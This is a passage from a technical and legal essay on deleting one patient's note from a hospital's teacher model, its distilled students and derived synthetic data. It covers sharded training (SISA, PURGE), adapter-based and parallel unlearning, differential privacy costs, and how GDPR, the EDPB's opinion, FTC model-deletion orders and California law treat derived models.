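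Existing experiments on individual examples come from image models and provide little evidence on this. In *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*, Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget the labels of certain photographs, then used them as teachers. On pictures of pets, one unlearned classifier gave the right label for 13% of the forgotten photographs, and a student distilled from it gave the right label for 11%. When the researchers also trained the student on the labels that it and its teacher agreed on most confidently, it reached 71%. Ordinary skill at recognising breeds, rather than memory of the forgotten photographs, could explain the whole recovery, because half the photographs of each affected breed had stayed in the training data and the original classifier labelled 90% of new photographs correctly. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) builds deletion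 into the distillation of image generators and usefully compares them with generators distilled from retrained teachers, but it measures forgetting by whole classes of image.

To find out whether the order works for records, researchers could plant several thousand fictional notes in a teacher's training data and unlearn half of them, chosen at random. They would then distil fresh students from the original teacher, from the unlearned teacher and from a teacher retrained without that half, always on the same texts and with none of the planted notes among them. If $s$ is the log-probability per token that a student gives to an unlearned note, the share of the inherited influence that remains is

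$$r = \frac{s_{\text{unlearned}} - s_{\text{retrained}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

If the students of the unlearned, retrained and original teachers had values of −1.94, −1.95 and −1.92, $r$ would be one third. A negative $r$ would mean that unlearning had overshot. The researchers would need many students of each kind to average out random variation. They would also need results for individual notes, since opposite errors could cancel out in the average. Lu and colleagues found that training on other records shifts a record's probability, which is another reason to use several reference students.

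The same experiment could include a relearning test if it had the right control. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on 40 of the forgotten examples and compared the recovery with what a retrained model learned from the same 40 examples. Running this test on the students, and measuring recovery only on the planted notes left out of the fine-tuning, would show whether they had inherited anything more than the probabilities. Also distilling the unlearned teacher into its own old weights would show how much of any improvement came from starting with fresh weights.

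## Removing a record from a whole chain of models

The hospital group trained its models without planning for deletions, so any record could influence every weight in the teacher and, through it, every weight in the student. A developer who expects deletion requests can divide the training so that each record reaches only a small, known part of the system. Retraining that part without the record then removes its influence exactly. But the division has to continue from the teacher into the student, and ordinary distillation breaks it.

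### Training in shards and slices

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, the standard method for removing a record from a single model.

1. Split the data at random into $S$ shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and never exchange weights or gradients between the models.
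3. Split each shard into $R$ slices. Train the shard's model on one slice and save its weights, then add another slice, continue training and save again, until the model has seen the whole shard.
4. To answer a query, run all $S$ models and combine their outputs by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.

To delete a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the weights saved just before that slice, removes the record and continues training from there. The other models were not trained on the record, so they stay as they are.

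For one request, the best possible speed-up over retraining everything is $(R+1)S/2$, or 110 times with 20 shards of 10 slices. This applies only when the record is in the last slice of its shard. A record in an early slice forces the developer to repeat nearly all of that shard's training. If every slice is equally likely, the average retraining time gives a speed-up of

$$S\cdot\frac{3R}{2R+1},$$

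or about 29 times in the same example. Slicing contributes a factor of only 1.4 to this, and it can never contribute more than 1.5 on average.

The advantage shrinks when requests affect several shards at once, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. Twenty requests spread at random over 20 shards would affect about 13 of them. Removing a single patient could affect about 10 if the patient's notes were scattered at random, since patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' corpus had about 14 notes each. A hospital should therefore keep each patient's notes in one shard.

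Each model in the example learns from only a twentieth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues call such models weak learners and expect them to lose the most accuracy on complex tasks. For those tasks, *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) recommends combining SISA with transfer learning, where each shard's model starts from one that already has general skills. A hospital could start every shard from the same public language model, as long as that model never trained on the hospital's notes. The hospital would still have to run 20 models to produce each answer.

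Combining the models is simpler with generated data. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) has each shard's model generate its own samples and joins them into one dataset. If a hospital made synthetic notes this way and labelled each note with the model that wrote it, deleting a record would require replacing only one model's notes.

### Why ordinary distillation breaks the division

Suppose a teacher consists of 32 such models and averages their probabilities. At some position in another patient's note, the model that trained on the deleted record gives "HIV" a probability of 0.40, but would have given it 0.08 without that record. This raises the teacher's average by 0.01. Every part of the student trains on these averages, starting with its first slice, so deleting one record from the teacher's data still requires retraining the whole student, even if the developer has split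 the student's own data into shards.

Quan and colleagues presented a remedy called PURGE at NeurIPS 2025. It assigns each part of the teacher to a single part of the student. With $M$ teacher parts and $N$ student parts, each student part has $c = M/N$ teacher parts.

1. Split the student's training data into $N$ shards, one for each student part.
2. Split each shard into $c$ chunks, one for each of that student part's teachers.
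3. Label the chunks with a growing group of teachers. One teacher labels the first chunk alone, two teachers average their probabilities for the next, and all $c$ of them label the last.
4. Split each chunk into $r$ slices, train the student part on them cumulatively as in SISA, and save its weights after each slice.
5. Average the outputs of all the student parts when answering a query.

With 32 teacher parts and 8 student parts, each student part has four teachers, say A, B, C and D. If the patient's note was in C's training data, the note could have influenced the labels of chunks 3 and 4 but not those of chunks 1 and 2. The developer corrects C, has the teachers relabel chunks 3 and 4, loads the student part's weights from the end of chunk 2 and resumes training from there. The other seven student parts never learned from C.

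The speed-up over retraining the whole student, averaged over which teacher part the deletion affects, is

$$N\cdot\frac{6c^2r+6c}{4c^2r+3cr+3c-r+3}.$$

With 32 student parts and one slice per chunk, $c$ and $r$ are both 1. The fraction is 12/12, so the speed-up is 32 times. With 8 student parts, $c$ is 4 and the fraction is 120/90, so the speed-up is about 10.7 times.

The fraction for 8 student parts comes from counting units of work. Training covers one chunk, then two, then three, then four, for a total of 10 units. Deleting a record from A's data means repeating all 10 units, from B's 9, from C's 7 and from D's 4. The average is 7.5, and 10 divided by 7.5 is 1.33.

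Quan and colleagues simulated 100 deletion requests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the measured times closely followed the formula. The timings cover only the student's retraining, not the time spent correcting the teacher or producing new labels.

For a student that is a single model ($N = 1$), like the one in the clinics, and a teacher with 32 parts, the formula gives a speed-up of only about 1.5 times. For a larger speed-up, the hospital would have to split the student too, and then run several models in each clinic.

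The number of slices involves a smaller trade-off. With 8 student parts, using four slices per chunk lowers the speed-up for deletions from the teacher's data to about 10.4 times, but makes deletions from the student's own data faster. If a note is in both datasets, the developer can save work by placing it so that both deletions affect the same student part at the same chunk. Otherwise, two student parts need partial retraining.

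### What the division costs in accuracy

The table compares PURGE with an ordinary distilled ensemble, in which every student part learns from the whole teacher. Both have 32 teacher parts and 32 student parts. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary distillation | PURGE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.08% | 97.16% |
| SVHN | 83.44% | 83.09% |
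| CIFAR-100 | about 26–27% | about 26–27% |

The growing group of teachers helps preserve accuracy. Using a different single teacher for each chunk made the labels change abruptly between chunks. With 32 teachers and one student part, this lowered accuracy on SVHN by 7.35 points compared with ordinary distillation, while PURGE lowered it by only 0.18 points.

PURGE therefore adds little to the accuracy lost by training in shards, but that loss can be severe. On CIFAR-100, even the teacher ensemble classified only 30.5% of the test images correctly, whereas a single network of the same design trained on all the images usually gets well over 70%. Each of the 32 teacher shards had only about 16 training images per class. If a hospital's archive were split the same way, a disease with 60 recorded cases would have about two per shard.

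All of these tests used small image classifiers, and Quan and colleagues leave language models to future work. The structure must also exist before training begins. The hospital can't divide its first model into shards now, because every weight in it already depends on all the notes.

### Adapters trained in shards

Adapters could make this structure practical for language models. Quan and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kumar and colleagues, who applied SISA to language tasks by retraining only small adapter layers within each shard. The large base model stays fixed, so the developer can run every shard on the same base and save many versions with little storage.

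*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes S³T, a method that can delete data without immediate retraining. It trains LoRA adapters in different layers of the model on successive slices of data. The adapter for slice 3 depends only on slices 1 to 3. If the patient's note is in slice 3, the developer switches off that adapter and all later ones, which removes the note's influence exactly. The model also loses everything it learned from the later slices, and a deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter. Training several copies with the slices in different orders reduces this risk, but covering every order of six slices would take 720 copies.

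A developer could also use adapters as the teacher parts in PURGE, with 32 of them on one public base model. Each would build on the base model's general knowledge of language and medicine, so the small shards should do less harm. This combination is untested. It could also remove only data that the adapters trained on, so it wouldn't help if the base model had trained on the patient's note.

### Editing every descendant at once

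Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, represent a network of existing models as a graph, with an arrow from each model to the models built from it. When someone asks for data to be deleted, a search finds the models trained on it and follows the arrows to all their descendants.

Retraining has to follow the same order, because each model needs a corrected parent. If each model takes a week to retrain, a chain of five would take five weeks. Some models also inherit the record's influence by more than one route. A billing model might start as a copy of the hospital's first model and later train on synthetic notes written by another copy. If the hospital corrected its models one generation at a time, it might have to update the billing model twice.

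Liu, Yu and colleagues avoid the waiting by editing all the models in parallel. Their method measures how strongly the predictions for a set of data depend on each weight $\theta_i$, using the Fisher information

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(x\mid\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

The method computes these values for the forget set in the model that trained on it, and for the ordinary training data in each descendant. It compares the two sets of values to find the weights that matter most to the deleted data, then rescales those weights. If a descendant inherited from several affected models, the method merges their values first and edits the descendant once. The forget-set values come from the original, uncorrected models, so the method can edit a descendant before its parent is corrected.

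In tests on classifiers, removing one class reduced accuracy on that class to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes averaged 94.53%. Removing several classes left accuracy at 1.07% on those classes and 84.77% on the rest. The method was 99% faster than the alternatives it was compared with.

Zero is the right target for a whole class, since a classifier that never saw a label can't produce it, but a single note has no obvious target. The method also compares models weight by weight, so it could apply to a department's fine-tuned copy but not to the clinics' smaller model, whose weights have no counterparts in the teacher. The hospital could still use the graph to find every model that needs attention.

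### A limit set before training

Differential privacy limits every record's influence in advance. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the usual definition. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

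This has the same form as the definition of approximate unlearning, but it covers every record before anyone requests deletion. If $D'$ is the data without the patient's note, a privately trained model already meets the approximate standard with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, even if the developer does nothing in response to a request.

If we ignore $\delta$, which developers set very small, an attacker who starts with even odds that the note was in the training data can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ by studying the model. The last column gives the highest detection rate that any attack could reach if it wrongly flagged 1% of records that were not in the data.

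| $\varepsilon$ | Greatest change in the odds | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Ponomareva and colleagues say that values up to 1 give strong protection, values up to 10 are reasonable, and above 10 the formal guarantee means little by itself. The table shows that the guarantee is very weak even at 8. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the bound allows, so models trained at such values may still leak little in practice, but this has to be tested.

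The bound passes to everything that a developer makes from the model without using the private data again. Let $f$ be any such later step, such as distilling a student or generating synthetic notes, and let $A$ be any set of results. The result is in $A$ exactly when the model is one that $f$ turns into a member of $A$. Writing $f^{-1}(A)$ for the set of those models,

$$\Pr[f(\mathcal{M}(D))\in A]=\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in f^{-1}(A)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(\mathcal{M}(D'))\in A]+\delta.$$

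If $f$ uses random numbers, the inequality holds for each choice of them and therefore on average. It also applies to the teacher, its students and their synthetic text together, because $f$ can produce all of them at once. Correcting only the teacher does not give this protection, because comparing the corrected teacher with the old student can expose the deleted record.

The guarantee weakens if a later step uses the patient's notes again. If the group trains the teacher privately with $\varepsilon = 2$ and then privately trains the student on the same notes with $\varepsilon = 2$, the simplest combined bound is 4. If it trains the student on the notes without privacy protection, the teacher's bound doesn't cover what the student learns from them directly. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a new private dataset from its users' data every month. After a year,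 the total $\varepsilon$ for someone whose data went into all 12 datasets could be 12 times the monthly value.

The definition of a "record" matters just as much. If the guarantee covers single notes at $\varepsilon = 2$, the simplest bound for a patient with 14 notes is $\varepsilon = 28$, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend protecting all of a person's data as one unit, usually with a cap on how many examples each person contributes. Even this gives weaker protection to facts that also appear in other people's data, such as a person's illness that several relatives discuss.

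### What private training costs

The usual training method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for every example and shrinks any that is longer than a limit $C$ to that length. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 is divided by 5. DP-SGD then adds random noise in proportion to $C$ before updating the weights. An unusual surname next to a rare diagnosis tends to produce a large gradient, so the limit most restricts the records that would otherwise leave the strongest traces.

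The noise obscures useful signals unless the batches are very large. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with one billion weights from scratch at $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. They used 2,048 chips and 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. This comes to about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or some 30 times as many as in the archive that trained the Apertus students. Google Research's announcement describes VaultGemma as the largest open model trained this way from the start, though the leading commercial models are far larger.

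| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. They detected no memorised text when they prompted their model with the openings of about a million training passages, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some. The privacy guarantee covers single sequences, but their data could include the same document up to seven times. For a one-sequence document that appeared seven times, the simplest privacy bound would be 14.

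The low trivia score is consistent with the results of Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI topics that appeared after the model's original training. They then had the model write articles on these topics and measured the share of claims in them that the real articles supported.

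| Training | AI topics | New science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$, the model was no more accurate on the AI topics than before fine-tuning, and it wrote false claims in place of the facts it had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training flattens the model's probabilities, which leaves more probability for wrong answers, and that a fact has to recur several times before the model learns it. Perplexity, the usual measure of quality, can hide the problem. The privately trained models often had better perplexity on the science topics than the ordinary model, although their claims were less accurate. A hospital would need to check a privately trained model's clinical statements directly,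 especially about rare diseases.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than private training from scratch. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha presented a workflow at a June 2026 conference for fine-tuning Gemma models on private data with the software library behind VaultGemma. The workflow protects only the fine-tuning data, which would be enough for the hospital if it started from a public model that had not been trained on its notes.

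Bourtoule and colleagues object that differential privacy limits a record's influence but doesn't remove it. Removing it completely would require $\varepsilon = 0$, and a model trained at that setting could learn nothing. The limit also loosens as deletion requests accumulate. If the hospital never retrains, the bound for each patient alone stays at 2, but after five requests, the simplest bound on the difference between the hospital's model and one retrained without all five patients is 10.

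### Choosing a method for the hospital

Retraining is the only way to remove the record exactly from the models the hospital already has. The group would remove the patient's note and its copies from every dataset, then retrain the first model and distil a new student, both from clean starting weights. It would then replace the adapters, fine-tuned copies and synthetic notes. Handling requests in batches would let one round of retraining cover many patients, but each would wait longer.

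A structure like PURGE's would make later deletions much faster, so the group could consider it for the next generation of models. The group would first need to test whether small shards leave the models accurate enough for clinical use. It could also decide then whether to use differential privacy, which suits a hospital that expects to share models or synthetic notes it can't recall.

Approximate unlearning can start immediately, but the group would have to run it on every model separately. If the student's training texts didn't include the note, the student carries at most a faint trace of it, and a method such as gradient ascent could easily make the note less probable than it is under the reference student. The group couldn't measure this without training the reference student, which would itself be the exact solution. The group could instead distil a fresh student from an unlearned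 teacher, or use UNDO to repair a damaged copy, but neither guarantees that a single note's influence is gone.

An output filter is the fastest but weakest measure. It can block answers that name the patient while the group prepares a replacement, but anyone with the model's file can run the model without the filter. Every clinic and department would need the filter. A simple version would also have to store the patient's name and perhaps the diagnosis, which is the information the patient wants the hospital to delete.

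Each option depends on different records, and the group has to start keeping most of them before any request arrives.

| Option | Records of data | Records of models | Records of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and redistillation | Every dataset that contains the note or a copy | Starting weights, training settings and the teacher version behind each student | Soft labels and synthetic text from each teacher version |
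| PURGE-like structure | The shard and slice of each patient's notes, and the order of the chunks | Which teacher part serves which student part, and all saved weights | The teacher versions that labelled each chunk |
| Approximate unlearning | The note itself and a suitable retain set | Every descendant, including quantised copies and adapters | Stored outputs that need separate deletion |
| Output filters | The names and facts to block | Every place where a descendant runs | Synthetic text already released, which the filter can't reach |
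| Differential privacy | The patients in each dataset and the cap on notes per patient | $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the protected unit for each training run | The private model or method behind each dataset |

Some of these records are sensitive or carry the note's influence. For example, weights saved after training on the note's slice still carry that influence, so the group has to delete them once it has retrained the affected part. Approximate unlearning requires the group to keep the note until it has corrected the last descendant model.

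Ponomareva and colleagues recommend recording, for every private synthetic dataset, the source data, the privacy unit, the method and its guarantee, the identities of the contributors, and any model checkpoints used to make it. They also recommend repeating the check for the data used to train each checkpoint, back through the whole chain. Searching for duplicate texts can miss people whose data was used more than once. For example, a hospital might make synthetic notes from January's records, train a model on them and then fine-tune it on February's records. A patient who visited in both months would have influenced the model twice, even if no note appeared in both sets, and only a list of patient identifiers would reveal this. The hospital would have to guard that list as carefully as the notes, because being on it could reveal that someone was a patient at an HIV clinic.

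## What deletion law asks of derived models

The hospital group's choice of method also depends on which of its models the law requires it to correct. European law covers a model that still contains information about the patient. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models because of the data used to build them. California's privacy law covers AI systems that can output personal information. A student model that carries only a faint trace of the note could fall under one of these rules but not the others.

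### The patient's request in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. Article 17, on the right to erasure, lets a person require the controller to erase their data without undue delay on certain grounds. For example, the controller may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn consent when the controller has no other legal basis for using it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, also lists unlawful use and a successful objection as grounds. The right has exceptions, so a hospital with a legal duty to keep medical files may have to keep a note in a patient's file while removing it from the training data.

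Once a controller has erased the data, Article 19 requires it to tell every recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also name the recipients if the patient asks. Article 19 doesn't require recipients to delete anything, but a recipient that is also a controller has its own duties under Article 17, and the patient can write to it directly.

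Both articles cover personal data and do not mention AI models. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the clinics' model contains such information about the patient, the group has to deal with that model as well as the teacher, because the group controls both.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considered when a model contains personal data. The opinion guides regulators and doesn't decide any particular case.

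According to the EDPB, a trained model is not always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in its weights even if nobody designed it to reveal them. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data helped to train it, there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model and of someone obtaining them through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the time, money and extra information an attacker would need.

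The EDPB didn't address distillation, so applying this test to a student model is an inference. A good average result wouldn't be enough, because the conditions apply to each person separately. Jagielski and colleagues found that some records are almost as easy to detect through a student as through its teacher, and the EDPB lists this kind of attack, membership inference, among those controllers might test. An output filter wouldn't be enough either, because regulators should also consider direct access to the model.

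The clinics' model would probably fail the test if someone could use it to recover the patient's diagnosis. If the only trace were a tiny rise in the note's probability, and detecting it took dozens of specially trained reference models, the group could argue that nobody is reasonably likely to do this. The argument would be stronger for a model that only clinic staff can use than for one the group published, because the EDPB allows regulators to expect different levels of testing in the two cases.

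The group would have to support its argument with documents. The EDPB suggests that these record who tested the model, how and with what results, as well as the ratio of training data to weights. Passing a test counts as evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

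A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for public text is a harder case. The EDPB limited its opinion to models trained with personal data and did not say whether soft labels count as personal data when they carry faint traces of a patient's note.

### Models trained unlawfully

The EDPB also set out three scenarios for a model whose developer had no valid legal basis for using the training data. The last column of the table applies each scenario to a student model, which the opinion does not do.

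| Scenario | EDPB's position | Implication for a student |
|---|---|---|
| The same controller uses a model that retains personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether the breach makes the later use unlawful | The developer's own student needs the same assessment if it retains the data |
| Another controller deploys a model that retains personal data | The new controller should have checked how the developer obtained the data | A company that acquires the student should ask about the teacher's data too |
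| The developer makes the model anonymous before deployment | The GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, so the breach shouldn't affect it | A student that passes the anonymity test could remain in use after the teacher's deletion |

For the second scenario, the EDPB mentions checking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. Velli (2024) likewise describes a duty on the new controller to confirm that the developer trained the model lawfully.

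Under the third scenario, a developer could train a teacher unlawfully, distil an anonymous student from it and keep the benefit. Regulators could still fine the developer for the original training, and the developer would have to do more than claim that the student is anonymous. But if the student really were anonymous, the GDPR would give regulators little reason to stop its use.

Regulators can order a developer to erase the unlawfully used data or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. They must weigh the risk to the people affected, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. The EDPB names retraining as a remedy that regulators may consider when deciding whether deletion is proportionate. The law firm CMS, in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, goes slightly further and lists an order to retrain among the possible measures.

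These scenarios may not fit the patient's case. If the group trained its model with valid consent, later withdrawal can trigger erasure but doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. The EDPB says much less about such a request. It mentions techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training only as extra safeguards, beyond what the law requires, for developers who rely on their own "legitimate interest" instead of consent. It also does not cover the stricter rules for health data.

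### Proposed changes to European law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments are not yet law. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

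A new Article 88bis in the Council's text would expressly allow developers to use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. A narrower exception would cover sensitive data, such as diagnoses, that remain in training data incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

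This exception would accept suppression where removal isn't possible. The hospital couldn't rely on it for its notes, because it collected them deliberately. A company that could rely on it might still have trouble with distillation, because supplying soft labels or a student model to another company could count as passing the data to a third party.

noyb's *AI* (2026), from an Austrian privacy campaign group, argues that Article 88bis would in effect put AI companies' profits above people's rights. The group also points out that the safeguards it refers to, including the right to object, would apply anyway. Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the usual balancing test, in which a person's interests can still outweigh the developer's. On either reading, a patient could still object to the use of their data, and a successful objection is a ground for erasure.

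The Commission had also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, which could have taken more derived models outside the GDPR. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The Council kept the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But Cornelißen explains that under another new provision, data with names replaced by codes would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify the people behind the codes. A company that received a student model trained on coded patient notes might argue that the model is likewise not personal data for that company. That argument would presumably fail if the company passed the model to someone who could identify the patients.

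### Orders to delete models in the United States

The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company that has misused data should be able to delete the data but keep models that don't contain the data. The FTC had just taken a strict position in its case against Everalbum, whose app stored users' photos. Its order covered "Affected Work Product", which the FTC defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users. This definition depends on how Everalbum developed a model, so the company couldn't keep one by showing that nobody could extract a photo from it.

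The FTC had already used similar wording in its 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, which covered work product that "originated, in whole or in part," from the misused data, as Digiday reports in *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to destroy models or algorithms built with data they had collected from children without the required parental consent.

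The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid extended the remedy to other companies' models. The FTC accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition in its shops without reasonable precautions. The law firm Baker Botts reports in *FTC settles with Rite Aid over facial recognition* that the company had to delete the images and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid also had to instruct third parties that had received the images to destroy models developed with them, according to Kilpatrick in *Companies deploying facial recognition continue to be watched*. According to the FTC, a federal judge entered the order in February 2024. The FTC used the remedy again that year, when it required the software company Avast to delete browsing data and the products or algorithms derived from it.

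Whether such wording covers a distilled student probably depends on how the developer made it. If Everalbum had run its teacher on users' photos and trained a student on the resulting soft labels, it would have developed the student using those photos. If it had run the teacher on other photos instead, the users' data would have reached the student only through the teacher's weights. "In whole or in part" and "derived from" arguably cover this indirect route, and the Cambridge Analytica wording fits it even better. But "using" could mean only direct use. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no court had to decide the point in those cases.

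These orders are penalties for breaking the law, and a patient can't obtain one just by asking for deletion. The FTC also generally has no authority over nonprofits, which include many American hospitals. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, lets patients ask a hospital to correct a record but gives them no general right to have it deleted.

### California's rule on AI systems

A 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy law, effective January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The rule applies to any system that can output such information, however it was built, so a distilled student that could output a customer's phone number would count as much as its teacher.

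The amendment's wording fits a student that reproduces a record much better than one that only reveals membership. It also doesn't specify what a business must do to the weights after a deletion request. Retraining would meet the duty, but it is unclear whether reliable suppression would, since a filtered system might no longer be "capable" of the output even if its weights could still produce it.

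California consumers can ask a business to delete information it collected from them. The business must pass the request on to its contractors and to third parties that bought or received the data, unless this would take disproportionate effort, an exception similar to the one in Article 19. The law exempts most patient records that other health privacy laws already cover, so the HIV patient probably could not use it against the hospital, though a fitness app's customer might be able to use it against the app's company.

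### When someone else holds the student

Suppose the group has licensed the clinics' model to another hospital company. If the model retains the patient's data, the licensee has received that data, and the group has to notify the licensee of the erasure under Article 19. The EDPB says this duty may apply between a developer and a deployer when the original training was unlawful. The group can't change the weights on the licensee's computers itself, and it can demand their replacement only if the contract allows it. The patient and the regulator can act against the licensee directly if it is a controller. In the United States, an order like Rite Aid's makes the offending company tell others to delete their models, but doesn't by itself bind companies that weren't parties to the case.

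If the group had published the model's weights, it might not know who had downloaded them. A controller that has made data public must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of the erasure request, as the consultancy DATUREX explains in *Art. 17 GDPR*. The full provision refers to links to the data and any "copy or replication" of them, and what counts as reasonable depends on cost and available technology. The group could post a notice and withdraw the old file. It is debatable whether a student distilled from the download is a "replication" of the patient's data, and someone who keeps the model for purely personal use falls outside the GDPR.

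A company might also have distilled a student from the group's paid interface without permission. The group can't notify a company it doesn't know about. If the group found out, it could sue for breach of its terms of use, but the patient couldn't. The patient's claim would be that the company is the controller of any personal data in the student and needs its own legal basis for using them. If the interface had revealed patients' data, the group might also have to report a data breach. Current rules require a report within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to pose a risk. The Council's text would require a report only where the risk was high, and would allow 96 hours.

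### How far the duty should reach

Supporters of a broad duty argue mainly that a company shouldn't profit from data it had no right to use. In the Everalbum case, Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, the World Privacy Forum likewise compares keeping the model to keeping the gains of misconduct. If the duty stopped at the first model, a company could distil that model, delete it, and carry on much as before.

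The argument is weaker when the developer trained its model lawfully. The hospital gained almost nothing from one patient's note, and retraining every derived model could be expensive and deprive other patients of useful models. Article 17, unlike Article 19, has no general exception for disproportionate effort. Proportionality matters mainly when a regulator chooses what to order, and the EDPB's factors would favour a lighter measure for a faint trace of one note than for thousands of unlawfully collected records.

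A duty based only on origin also has no obvious limit. If another developer's web crawl picked up a few of the hospital's synthetic notes, the resulting model would have been developed "in part" using the patient's record, however little the record affected it. The EDPB's test sets a limit, because a model falls outside the GDPR once the chance of obtaining anyone's data from it is insignificant.

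That test is much harder to apply. A patient outside the hospital has no reference models to compare the student with, and a regulator would need considerable expertise and compute to repeat the group's tests. A student's origin is easier to prove if the developer recorded which teacher version and which data went into it. Without such records, the patient may be unable to show even that the student came from the hospital's model. A rule that penalizes traceable derived models also gives careless developers a reason not to start keeping records.
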